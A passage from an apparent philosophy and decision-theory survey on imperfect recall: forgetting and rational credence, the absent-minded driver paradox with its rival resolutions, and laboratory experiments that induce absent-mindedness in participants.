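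Restricting the rules has a more practical drawback. Next year the diner will need a credence about tonight's dinner, and the traveler needs one at the gate. The restricted rules no longer yield the wrong credences, but they don't yield 0.1 for the diner or 1/2 for the traveler either. As Hedden objects, a theory of rational belief should give the right answer about Shangri-La rather than no answer.

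### Forgetting as a misfortune

David Christensen argued in 1991 that beliefs held at different times need not be consistent with one another, any more than the beliefs of two different people do. On this view, forgetting is a misfortune, and the losses that result from it don't show that anyone was irrational.

Learning can produce the same kind of loss. In Bradley's example, someone has a credence of 0.5 on Sunday that Monday will be cloudy, and pays £5 for a ticket that returns £10 if it isn't. On Monday they see clouds, raise their credence to 0.9, and pay £9 for a ticket that returns £11 if the day counts as cloudy. They lose £3 if it does and £4 if it doesn't, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to raise their credence when they saw the clouds.

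Briggs objects that people could not reason or plan if their earlier and later selves agreed no better than strangers. Christensen's comparison with two people also seems to excuse someone who changes their mind on a whim. Maher (1992) suggests a way to distinguish that person from the diner and the traveler. He denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates it. The diner and the traveler don't choose to lose their certainty, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. But this leaves open what they should believe afterward.

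### Rationality one moment at a time

According to time-slice rationality, which Hedden and Sarah Moss have defended, what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what they believed at other times. Past experience matters only through its effect on their present state of mind. In Hedden's version, a person's beliefs about their own past or future credences also have no more authority than their beliefs about other people's credences.

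One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. Hedden thinks we can use each copy's evidence to work out what that copy should believe without settling this question. To apply conditionalization, we would have to settle it first, because the rule relates a person's credences only to their own earlier ones.

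He replaces it with synchronic conditionalization, which says that one's credence in H should be P(H | E). Here P is the uniquely rational prior, meaning the credences one should have before any evidence, and E is all the evidence one has now. If evidence only accumulates, the results match ordinary conditionalization. If the agent loses evidence, its credence changes to fit what remains. The rule gives the diner a credence of 0.1 after a year and the traveler a credence of 1/2 on arrival.

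This works only if every body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without gaining any evidence. If the evidence supports only one state of belief, Frank is wrong most of the time. If it permits several, he might hold a permissible view at every moment, and it is hard to say what he has done wrong without comparing his beliefs over time.

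Many epistemologists think the same evidence can permit several views, since reasonable jurors can disagree after the same trial. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background information, and that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. He also offers a fallback rule against being disposed, at any time, to abandon one's credences for others. But people do not always act on their dispositions, so he grants that this rule might still allow large swings in belief. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules about how beliefs should change with rules for a single moment fail, and sketches a new attempt.

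Another objection is that two agents can be alike now and still have different evidence. Weatherson (2015) argues for this in *Memory, Belief and Time* using a variant of Shangri-La, on the grounds that facts about the past can remain evidence without being inferred from how things seem. If the traveler's evidence still includes the fact that he saw the mountains, Hedden's formula gives him a credence of 1 in heads. Hedden would answer that the traveler no longer knows this fact, because he could easily have had the same belief and been wrong. The time-slice theory therefore needs an account of when memory preserves knowledge before it can give the traveler a credence of 1/2.

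### Rules that allow for lost certainty

Other philosophers keep a rule about change but extend it to forgetting. Spohn (2023) adds a backward-looking counterpart to Reflection, under which an agent who has forgotten something, or changed for the worse in some other way, defers to its earlier credences. On arrival, the traveler knows that he was certain of whichever side the coin showed. If he thinks it equally likely that he was certain of heads or of tails, deferring gives a credence in heads of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2. But if he were 80% confident that he had been certain of heads, deferring would give 0.8. He can't estimate what he used to believe without already having a credence about the coin, so this principle alone doesn't determine the answer. The diner has the same problem.

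Michael Titelbaum's *Quitting Certainties* (2013) compares what an agent is certain of at two times. Its credence in H at the first time, given everything it becomes certain of by the second, must equal its credence at the second time, given everything it has stopped being certain of. When the agent only gains certainties, this is ordinary conditionalization. When it only loses them, the rule runs in reverse: if it supposed the lost certainties true, it should recover its old credences. (Beliefs about what time it is, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, need further rules.)

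Comparing the diner's credences tonight and next year does not determine how confident he should be next year that he ate spaghetti. The rule requires only that he then be certain he ate spaghetti on the supposition that he did, which is true whatever his credence is. The 0.1 comes from comparing next year with a moment before dinner, when he thought spaghetti 10% likely and had no other relevant certainties. The traveler can likewise compare his arrival with the time before he left. Before leaving, his credence in heads, given that he would arrive seeming to remember the mountains, was 1/2, so his credence in heads on arrival should be 1/2.

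Titelbaum's rule gives the right answer in both cases without assuming a uniquely rational prior, but it needs an earlier moment when the person was still uncertain. Suppose someone has been certain of a fact for as long as they have had any opinion about it, and then forgets it. They have no earlier uncertainty to return to, so the rule permits any credence in that fact. Hedden's rule still gives this person an answer if a uniquely rational prior exists.

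## The absent-minded driver: what to plan and what to do on the road

An absent-minded agent may have faced the same decision a few minutes ago and not know it, whereas someone who has forgotten a coin toss or a dinner still knows which decision they face. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard example, the absent-minded driver, in 1997.

A man sits in a bar, planning his trip home. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which gives a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining the 17th exit instead of the second to make his forgetting more plausible. Both exits lie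 in one information set, so any instruction he gives himself at the bar applies at both.

### Planning without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomize. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. No plan takes him home, so his best plan is to continue.

He then comes to an exit. Because his plan takes him past both exits, he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan, so he now prefers to exit. His preference has changed even though he wants the same things as before and has learned nothing, since he knew at the bar that he would come to an exit.

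He cannot settle on exiting either. A driver who exits never reaches the second exit, so he must be at the first, where exiting is worth 0. Continuing then looks better, but deciding to continue brings back the belief that made exiting attractive. Without a coin to flip, the driver has no stable answer on the road, and his planning conflicts with his acting.

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two principles that both seem hard to give up. Someone who has found the best plan need not reconsider it unless their information or values change, so the driver should continue. But a person should also always do what has the highest expected value given their current beliefs, and by that standard he should exit.

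### Planning with a coin

The driver can also randomize, continuing with probability p at each exit and making a fresh draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected value at the bar is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The planning-optimal strategy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 5/4, more than the 1 he gets by always continuing to the motel.

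Tossing one coin at the bar would not help, because the driver would follow the result at both exits and get either 0 or 1. Tossing a coin at each exit helps because he might then do different things at two places he cannot tell apart.

John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomizing can help a lone agent only if the agent is absentminded, because otherwise expected value is linear in the probability of each action. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse, that for any decision tree with absentmindedness, some assignment of payoffs makes randomizing strictly better than every pure strategy. One such assignment pays 1 for an outcome that the agent can reach only by acting differently on two visits to the same information set, such as the driver's home, and 0 for everything else. No pure strategy reaches that outcome, but randomizing over all the actions sometimes does.

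The driver's formula contains p² because he may have to make the same choice twice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes how finding the best plan under imperfect recall amounts to maximizing a polynomial in the action probabilities, and how any polynomial over such a set of probabilities corresponds to some decision problem of this kind. The driver's polynomial has a single peak, but others have several, and an agent that tests only small changes to its plan may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

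### What the driver wants on the road

Suppose the driver leaves the bar intending to continue with probability 2/3. Every trip takes him to the first exit, and two trips in three take him to the second, so three out of every five visits are to the first. If he uses this proportion as his credence, he is 3/5 confident that he is at the first exit. Other ways of setting his credence give other figures, but the conflict remains unless he is certain that he is at the first exit.

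Let him now choose a new p for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p², as it was at the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected value is therefore

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 looks to be worth 9/5, while keeping to 2/3 is worth 8/5. He wants to exit twice as often as he planned.

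A driver who continues with probability p = 1/3 would reach the second exit less often, though. His credence in being at the first would rise to 3/4, and the best p would then be 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives 5/12, then 11/24, and eventually converges to 4/9. A driver who plans p = 4/9 has a credence of 9/13 that he is at the first exit, and with that credence 4/9 is the best choice. It is the only time-consistent strategy. At the bar, however, it is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than tossing a fair coin at each exit, so he would not plan it.

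The conflict can arise even when the best plan involves no lottery. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent goes left or right at two junctions it cannot tell apart, and then left or right at a gate. Going left every time pays 1. Going left at the first junction, right at the second and right at the gate pays 3, and every other route pays 0. The best plan is always to go left, and no lottery does as well. At a junction, though, the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Going right from then on would pay 0 if it is at the first and 3 if it is at the second, so the expected value is 1.5. That is more than the 1 it would get by continuing left, so the agent wants to abandon the best plan.

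We can find the source of the disagreement by calculating what the driver gains from continuing slightly more often. At the first exit, continuing gains him 4 − 3p, because exiting there is worth 0 and reaching the second exit is worth 4 − 3p. At the second exit, continuing loses him 3, because he gets 1 instead of 4. He reaches that exit with probability p, so the expected loss is 3p. At the bar, he counts each exit once and gets 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3.

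On the road he counts the loss at the second exit twice, once because he may be at the first exit, choosing for both, and again because he may already be at the second. The total becomes 4 − 9p, which is zero at 4/9. We can remove the extra 3p simply by denying either that a driver at the first exit chooses for the second or that a driver at the second exit chooses afresh. Different replies published alongside Piccione and Rubinstein's paper reject each assumption.

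### Controlling only the present action

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver reasons differently at the bar and on the road, but deny that this leads to any paradox or inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit determines only what he does there, but he knows that he will reason the same way at both exits. They therefore test a strategy by whether it is action-optimal, meaning that no other action at the current exit would do better if his behavior at the other exit were held fixed.

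The plan of continuing with probability 2/3 passes this test. The driver's credence that he is at the first exit is 3/5, so exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues at the first exit, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 for a payoff of 4, or drive on with probability 2/3 for a payoff of 1, so his expected payoff is 2. Continuing now is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

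For each of five plans, the next table compares a driver who can choose for the rest of the trip with one who controls only his present action.

| Planned p | Value at the bar | Credence in first exit | Best new p for the rest of the trip | Better single action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | Either |
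| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Exit |

Only 2/3 survives in the last column. In general, the value of continuing now minus the value of exiting now is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of the planning curve divided by the average number of exits the driver reaches. The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so he is indifferent between continuing and exiting there. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved in their original paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal. *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, by Board, shows that this result depends on partitional information by constructing a counterexample without it.

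Wittbrodt argues that the choice at the other exit should be held fixed, because an absentminded agent that departs from its plan will forget having done so and therefore cannot depart at every exit at once. In his model of bargaining, the absentminded negotiator likewise takes their own later behavior as given, and in equilibrium acts like someone who committed at the start to one probability of accepting an unfavorable offer, whatever the round. The model can also fit negotiators with good memories, such as a committee that knows the date but works under a mandate that ignores how many rounds remain. Isbell had a similar case in mind, an organization whose agents share goals but can receive only simple instructions. In such an organization, an employee at one exit cannot decide for a colleague at the next.

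### Action-optimal plans that are not the best

The converse of Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem fails. Suppose we change the payoffs so that the first exit leads to a guest house worth 1, the second leads to the dangerous area worth 0, and the road beyond them leads home, worth 2. A plan to continue with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², so the best plan is to always continue, which is worth 2.

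A driver who plans always to exit knows that any exit he reaches is the first. Exiting gets him 1. If he continues just this once, he will exit at the next opportunity and get 0. Always exiting is therefore action-optimal, although it is worth half as much as the best plan. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also action-optimal. Under this plan, he is 4/5 confident that he is at the first exit, and exiting and continuing are each worth 4/5. When he evaluates this plan at the bar, however, it is worth 7/8, the lowest value of any available plan.

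A driver who could choose for both exits at once would reject both of these plans, since continuing all the way gets him 2. Assuming full control therefore gives the right answer here, although it gives the wrong one in the original problem. Aumann and colleagues accept that a driver on the road may be stuck with an inferior plan. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that, because of his absentmindedness, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". A driver who already has the best plan can reassure himself by checking that it is action-optimal, but he cannot use that check to find the best plan.

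The test also gives no answer in the original problem if the driver cannot randomize. If he plans to continue, exiting now is worth 2 instead of 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, so he would get home by continuing now and exiting at the second. Aumann and colleagues consider this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, which may not include randomizing.

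### Why the trip looks better from the road

Even a driver who keeps to his plan values the trip more at an exit, where he expects 8/5, than at the bar, where he expects 4/3. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, in another of the 1997 replies, point out that at the bar he would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse it, even though he had known he would reach one.

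Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, explain the change with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. At the start, the passenger's credence that it will pass both is 1/4. At an intersection, his credence that it is the first is 2/3, so his credence that the car will pass both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. He can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start he expects to lose $5 by buying it, but at an intersection he expects to gain $3.33.

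The passenger is right to refuse a ticket at the start but accept one on the road. If he buys on the road, he buys one ticket at every intersection he reaches. Half the time he buys one and loses $30. A quarter of the time he buys two and loses $60, and the remaining quarter he buys two and gains $140, so on average he gains $5. Trips that go past both intersections count for more on the road because he buys twice on them. He could have worked this out before leaving, and his best plan would have been to do what he does.

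The driver's 8/5 is likewise an average over visits. The trip is worth 4/3 from the first exit and 2 from the second, and 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion through a somewhat different analysis. The driver has no reason to abandon his strategy, even though he reassesses it without any unexpected news.

### Reconsidering only at the first exit

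Halpern removes the double counting in the other way. He lets the driver choose for the whole remaining trip, but assumes that anyone who reconsiders a plan does so at the first opportunity. The driver therefore believes he is at the first exit when he reviews his plan. His expected value is 4p − 3p², just as it was at the bar, so p = 2/3 is still the best choice.

Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. If the driver wants to change his plan, he might infer that he must be at the first exit, since otherwise he would have changed it already. But then, if he reviews the plan and confirms it, he should also infer that he may well have done the same one exit ago, so he cannot rule out being at the second.

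Battigalli's constrained time consistency also supports 2/3. It lets an agent revise its later instructions only for situations that the original plan would never have led to. The driver's plan leads to his only information set, so he has no later instructions to revise and controls only his present action.

### Two agents at the wheel

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa rejects the driver's decision tree. He argues that we can and should describe decision problems so that no course of events passes through the same information set twice. His version replaces the driver with two agents who share payoffs. Each is equally likely to act first, and neither learns the order. Each agent acts at most once and takes the other's behavior as given.

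Suppose the other agent continues with probability q. If you exit, you get 4 when you act second and the other agent has continued, and 0 otherwise, so your expected payoff is 1/2 × 4q = 2q. If you continue, you can expect 4 − 3q when you act first. When you act second, you get 1 if the other agent has continued and 0 otherwise, so your expected payoff from continuing is 1/2 × (4 − 3q) + 1/2 × q = 2 − q. The two payoffs are equal at q = 2/3, so if both agents continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing. This is the driver's best plan, and it is the only equilibrium in which the agents behave alike.

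In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who exits acts first and they get 0, and half the time that agent acts second and they get home. They get 2 on average, which is more than the driver can achieve with any plan.

The driver could get this 2 if the exits had colors. Suppose one is red and the other blue, and he doesn't know which comes first, with either order equally likely. The colors tell him nothing about where he is, but they let him give himself two instructions instead of one. He can plan to exit at red and continue at blue, which takes him home half the time. Gilboa gives the driver the same kind of label by treating him as two distinguishable selves. Piccione and Rubinstein object that nobody would think of the drive as involving two selves who are equally likely to go first, and that Gilboa's description rules out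 by definition any control over the later exit.

### Whether absentmindedness fits a classical decision tree

Recent work on the foundations of game theory supports Gilboa's claim that the original tree breaks the rules of classical decision theory. In Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger's framework, each point in a decision tree is the set of outcomes that are still possible, and choosing means keeping some of these outcomes and discarding the rest. Continuing at the first exit keeps both home and the motel, while continuing at the second keeps only the motel. A single choice called "continue" would therefore have to both include and exclude home, which no set of outcomes can do.

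More generally, no path in such a framework can cross the same information set twice. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, extends the framework to problems that involve chance and calls this fact the Heraclitus property, after the philosopher's remark about stepping into the same river twice. Rapsch recommends separating the phenomenon, someone who cannot tell two exits apart, from any particular model of it, rather than concluding that absentmindedness is incompatible with classical decision theory or that decision trees are less general than their defenders believe. The phenomenon contains no contradiction, and the paradox seems to come from the model.

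In *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, Rapsch (2024) translates Gilboa's version into the framework to show that another model is available. A random draw decides which agent comes first, and each agent can use a private random number to randomize their choice. Rapsch proves that the result is a well-formed decision problem with imperfect information and perfect recall.

Perfect recall is easy to achieve here, because an agent that acts at most once has nothing to remember. The translation also keeps the feature that Piccione and Rubinstein objected to, which is that the two agents need not behave alike. Rapsch has shown that classical theory can describe a forgetful driver. But that driver has an opportunity the original one lacks, because the outcome worth 2 is still available unless we add a rule against it.

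### Choosing a policy instead of an action

The driver could also stop asking where he is. At each exit, he could work out which strategy was best to plan at the bar, arrive at 2/3 again, and carry it out. An agent following Wei Dai's updateless decision theory would do this. It chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. It judges each policy by how well the policy does across all the possibilities the agent started with.

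We can picture the trip as a short computer program that calls the same decision procedure at each exit and gives it a fresh random number. Nothing in the input shows which exit the call is for, so the procedure has to apply the same rule both times. The average payoff is highest if the rule is to exit for one third of the possible numbers.

Choosing a policy avoids the weaknesses of action-optimality. A driver without a coin still has an answer, which is to continue. He never ends up at the guest house when he could have been at home. He also needs no credence about his location, which avoids the conflict with Savage's requirement that states be independent of the agent's acts. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that one could resolve the paradox by not calculating expected value this way at any information set where the probabilities depend on the agent's own actions there.

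The driver still has some reason to care where he is, for instance if a hitchhiker offers him a bet on it, and the policy view does not explain how his credence about his location should affect what he does. His case is also unusually easy for the view, because he learns nothing after leaving the bar. In the coin problem, the best policy has the agent stop after seeing heads, but only because its later guess would have to suit tails. An agent who follows that policy gives weight to tails even though it knows the coin landed heads.

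### A program that asks "Y or N"

Piccione and Rubinstein answered the replies in the same year. They grant that the driver may control only his present action, but see no compelling reason to treat this as the only correct reading. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the later exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process convinces a driver that changing his mind now is an isolated event that gives no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same question. Aumann and colleagues had also complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario with a paradox in it. Piccione and Rubinstein replied by comparing this to the barber paradox, where nobody can produce a barber who shaves exactly those people who do not shave themselves.

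They then describe a new version of the case. A computer program finds the rational strategy for any problem structured like the driver's, and he runs it at every exit he reaches. The program displays its answer and prompts him to type Y or N. If he types Y, it carries out its answer. If he types N, it is replaced by a simpler program that continues with some probability p* at this exit and any later one. It seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is, since the first program has already found the rational strategy.

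Suppose the program's answer is 2/3, and the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing Y is then worth 8/5, and typing N is worth 8/5 + (6/5)p* − (9/5)p*², which is more than 8/5 whenever p* is between 0 and 2/3. If p* is 1/3, for example, typing N is worth 9/5. Only 4/9, the time-consistent strategy, never gives him a reason to type N. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to invent a different test that 4/9 would fail.

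In this version the driver does control the later exit, so the reply that he controls only his present action no longer helps him. But the keyboard also changes what he can plan at the bar. Once he types N, he will behave differently for the rest of the trip, so the machine keeps a record of a past he has forgotten. Suppose p* is 1/3 and he plans to type N one time in four. If he types N at the first exit, his expected payoff is 1. If he types Y there, he reaches the second exit with probability 2/3, where his expected payoff is 3 after typing N and 2 after typing Y, or 9/4 on average. The whole plan has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 × 9/4 = 11/8.

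This is more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y, so the driver is right to be dissatisfied with that, and he could have reached the same conclusion at the bar. The example shows that 2/3 is only part of the best plan once he can make a change last, but it does not show that planning and acting conflict when he cannot.

### Whether the case has one right answer

Most of the replies reach 2/3, but by incompatible arguments. Barton Lipman considers a driver who expects to keep using the strategy he picks now at every later exit, which leads back to 4/9. He and Ken Binmore offer arguments for strategies other than the planning-optimal one. Lipman also objects to the idea of a single true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation.

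Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him. They think decision theory and game theory "cannot give sharp answers" here, and that a theorist can only clarify the logic of each approach. They also endorse Binmore's suggestion that the matter will stay mysterious until we have satisfactory models of agents' reasoning procedures. Such a model would have to specify what prompts the driver to reconsider, whether he remembers his strategy, and whether a change he makes at one exit will still apply at the next.

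They have less doubt about what the driver should plan. In the original paper, they call commitment to the planning-optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". None of the replies offers a plan worth more than 4/3 to a driver with two identical exits and no keyboard. But they leave open whether a driver who has made no such commitment, and who believes he can still choose for the rest of the trip, is mistaken to prefer exiting more often.

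## How people behave when made absent-minded

The rival accounts of what the driver controls also make different predictions about people. Someone who reasons as if choosing for the whole remaining trip will, once on the road, exit more often than they planned, while someone who has the best plan and thinks they control only the present action has no reason to change that plan. Testing these predictions requires participants who can't tell whether they have already made a choice, which is hard to arrange in an experiment.

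### Two people in place of one forgetful driver

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can't make anyone absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version of the problem instead. When players changed partners at random, behavior came close to the equilibrium in which both continue with the same probability, which is also the driver's best plan. In a second treatment, fixed pairs played repeatedly and learned to coordinate, with one partner exiting and the other continuing.

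The difference makes sense, because only partners who keep meeting can settle into roles. But nobody in this experiment forgot anything; the rules gave each player control of only one exit. The experimenters also didn't ask for a plan in advance, so the results don't show whether a lone driver would abandon a plan. Players who care about their partner's earnings, or who like to leave their partner a decision to make, may also exit less than they would alone.

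### Forgetting under time pressure

Deck and Sarangi (2006) make that last criticism in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, and they found a way to make a single person forget. They gave handheld computers to 54 students in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, a student saw a road map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay on the highway, while also matching a letter for ten cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, but never in consecutive rounds. The first choice on a map applied to its first exit and the second choice to its second exit.

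In a memory test afterwards, the students recognized 63% of the maps they had seen but also claimed to recognize more than half of the new ones. They averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, when guessing would have given them 7. They could still choose sensibly when memory didn't matter. On three maps where staying at both exits was plainly best, over 40% of the students did so every time. Chance alone would have led fewer than 2% to do this.

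One map paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end of the road, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to each payoff. The best plan is to take the first exit one time in three, but 65% of the students took it. On a map that paid $2, $5 and $3, 77% took the first exit, although the best plan is to take it only one time in four.

Finally, the students planned by giving a single instruction, exit or stay, which applied at both exits. On the first of these maps, 54% gave the instruction to stay after having taken the first exit. The published version, *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2009), describes the behavior as consistent with a large portion of participants falling prey to the paradox.

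The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the students could randomize on the road but not in their instruction. On the $1, $5, $2 map, the better instruction is to stay, which is worth $2. A driver who can randomize at each exit does better by staying with probability 2/3, which is worth $2.33 on average. A student could therefore give the right instruction, take the first exit a third of the time on the road, and still be consistent.

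This doesn't explain why 65% took the first exit, but some of the students' choices to exit are hard to explain on any theory. Two other maps paid $1, $4, $3 and $2, $5, $4. The second pays a dollar more at each location, and staying is best on both, whether one is planning or acting. Yet 36% took the first exit on one map and 64% on the other. Deck and Sarangi consider whether students falsely remembered having seen the map before, but that should have affected choices on both maps equally.

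### An urn instead of a yes or no

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, removed the time limit and let people randomize at both stages. Their participants, 144 students in Jena, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The number of "continue" balls set p, the probability of continuing. The computer drew a ball at the first exit, put it back, and drew again at the second exit if the first ball was marked "continue".

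When planning, a participant filled one urn for each map, and it applied at both exits. When acting, the participant met each map twice among many others and filled an urn each time. Ten of the payoff versions had their highest payoff at the second exit, as in the driver's problem. Four others had an obvious best choice, to check that participants understood the task. Each version appeared in four background colors, which made individual maps harder to remember. Including some extra maps that filled the opening rounds, the acting stage had 144 choices.

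The only difference from the original game is that participants in this experiment, as in Deck and Sarangi's, always make a second choice, whereas a driver who takes the first exit never faces one. The second choice has no effect on the payoff if the participant has already exited. Someone who continues with probability 2/3 should therefore be 1/2 confident of being at the first exit, 1/3 confident of being at the second, and 1/6 confident that the choice doesn't matter. Excluding the last case, the other two have probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, exactly as for the driver, so the theoretical recommendations stay the same. But reaching a choice is no longer informative, because participants choose twice whatever they do.

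### Making sure that people were lost

Half of the participants faced what Levati and colleagues call induced absentmindedness. The first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second exit, and people couldn't tell which urn they were filling only because there were so many maps. A map that appears late in the session is more likely to be on its second showing, and participants used this clue, putting fewer "continue" balls in the urn as the session went on.

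For the other half, the computer imposed absentmindedness by deciding at random which of a participant's two urns applied to which exit, so neither memory nor timing could help. If the experimenters had asked for both urns together, participants could have filled one entirely with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls, as Huck and Müller's fixed pairs learned to do. Spreading the two choices over a long session made that difficult.

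To measure how unsure people were of their position, the experimenters asked half of each group to guess, at every choice, whether they were at the first or the second exit, and to bet on the guess. The safest bet won or lost 1 unit and was best for anyone less than 2/3 sure. The riskiest won 5 or lost 15 and was worth choosing only for someone more than 5/6 sure. People with induced absentmindedness chose the safest bet 85.2% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people with imposed absentmindedness, who had only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The first group therefore seem to have felt about as unsure as the second. They chose the riskiest bet more often, however (5.1% against 1.0%), and Levati and colleagues estimate the amount of real recall at about 2–3%.

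### Less continuing on the road

On average, participants chose a lower p when acting than when planning in all ten versions and all four treatments. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 37 of the 40 comparisons and at the more usual 5% level in 35. The five that were not significant at 5% all involved imposed absentmindedness. The average p when acting was 69.0% of its planned value with induced absentmindedness and 85.1% with imposed.

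The next table gives the average p, in percent, for three of the versions. The payoffs are for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. Each cell shows the planned figure, then the figure when acting.

| Treatment | 0, 40, 10 (best plan 66.7) | 30, 70, 30 (best plan 50) | 20, 50, 30 (best plan 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced, with bets | 78.0 → 44.4 | 52.9 → 35.1 | 63.0 → 42.3 |
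| Induced, no bets | 76.6 → 53.4 | 53.8 → 35.8 | 63.7 → 49.7 |
| Imposed, with bets | 74.1 → 69.4 | 50.7 → 41.5 | 61.5 → 56.4 |
| Imposed, no bets | 80.0 → 76.2 | 53.3 → 43.1 | 63.9 → 58.4 |

The first version is the driver's problem with every payoff multiplied by ten. With imposed absentmindedness, the drop in this version is small, and without bets it is one of the three drops that are not significant (p-value 0.221).

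Everyone planned first and acted second, so the order could explain the drop. People may have become careless after two hundred choices, and they did make more mistakes when acting, even on the versions with an obvious answer. But careless choices should drift toward 50%. So should the choices of people who partly remember where they are, since they would continue at the first exit and leave at the second. Practice should bring people closer to the best plan. In the version that pays 30, 70 and 30, the best plan is itself 50%. People planned about that, then went well below it in every treatment, which carelessness, partial memory and practice don't explain.

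The 20, 50, 30 version helps to separate the two accounts of control. Participants there planned to continue 61–64% of the time on average, below the best rate of 75%, though individual plans varied. A driver with such a plan who controls only the present action does better by continuing, so under the test that Aumann and colleagues propose, he should continue more often than he planned. Participants continued less often than they planned, as a driver who thinks he can choose for the rest of the trip would. The driver's own version can't separate the accounts in this way, because people planned to continue too often there and both accounts recommend exiting more.

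But the change was much smaller than the full-control account predicts. A driver who plans p = 74% in the 0, 40, 10 version and then chooses afresh for the whole remaining trip should cut p to about 30%. With imposed absentmindedness, participants who had planned 74.1% went down only to 69.4%.

### Acting on a guess

The guesses suggest another explanation, that people acted on where they guessed they were. With imposed absentmindedness, a guess about one's location carries no information, so it should not affect what one does, but it clearly did. In the 0, 40, 10 version, people who guessed that they were at the first exit chose an average p of 74.8%, almost exactly what the group had planned, while those who guessed the second chose 59.4% and accounted for the whole drop. People who placed riskier bets also departed further from their plans.

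Piccione and Rubinstein's driver gives weight to both possible locations and finds that exiting is better on average. A person who picks one location and acts as if they were there may also exit more than planned. The two kinds of reasoning are hard to tell apart when the highest payoff is at the second exit.

One of the check versions separates them by paying 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end. The best plan is always to exit, and a driver who weighs both locations with that plan in mind has no reason to change it. But someone who imagines being at the second exit will want to drive on to get 30 instead of 10. The average probability of driving on (p) rose from 2.1% when planning to 22.6% when acting. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes behave as if they knew where they were, though they want further experiments to test the idea.

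Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the drop in p either. In the 30, 70, 30 version with imposed absentmindedness, even people who guessed they were at the first exit chose a p of 46.3%, below the planned 50.7%. The drop also appeared among people who weren't asked to guess, although they may have guessed privately.

### What behavior can say about rationality

Theorists disagree about how an absent-minded person should choose, so experiments here can't count departures from an agreed standard as errors, as experiments on choice usually do. A person who departs from their plan once on the road might be making a mistake, following a calculation that Piccione and Rubinstein consider legitimate, or correcting a plan that was poor to begin with.

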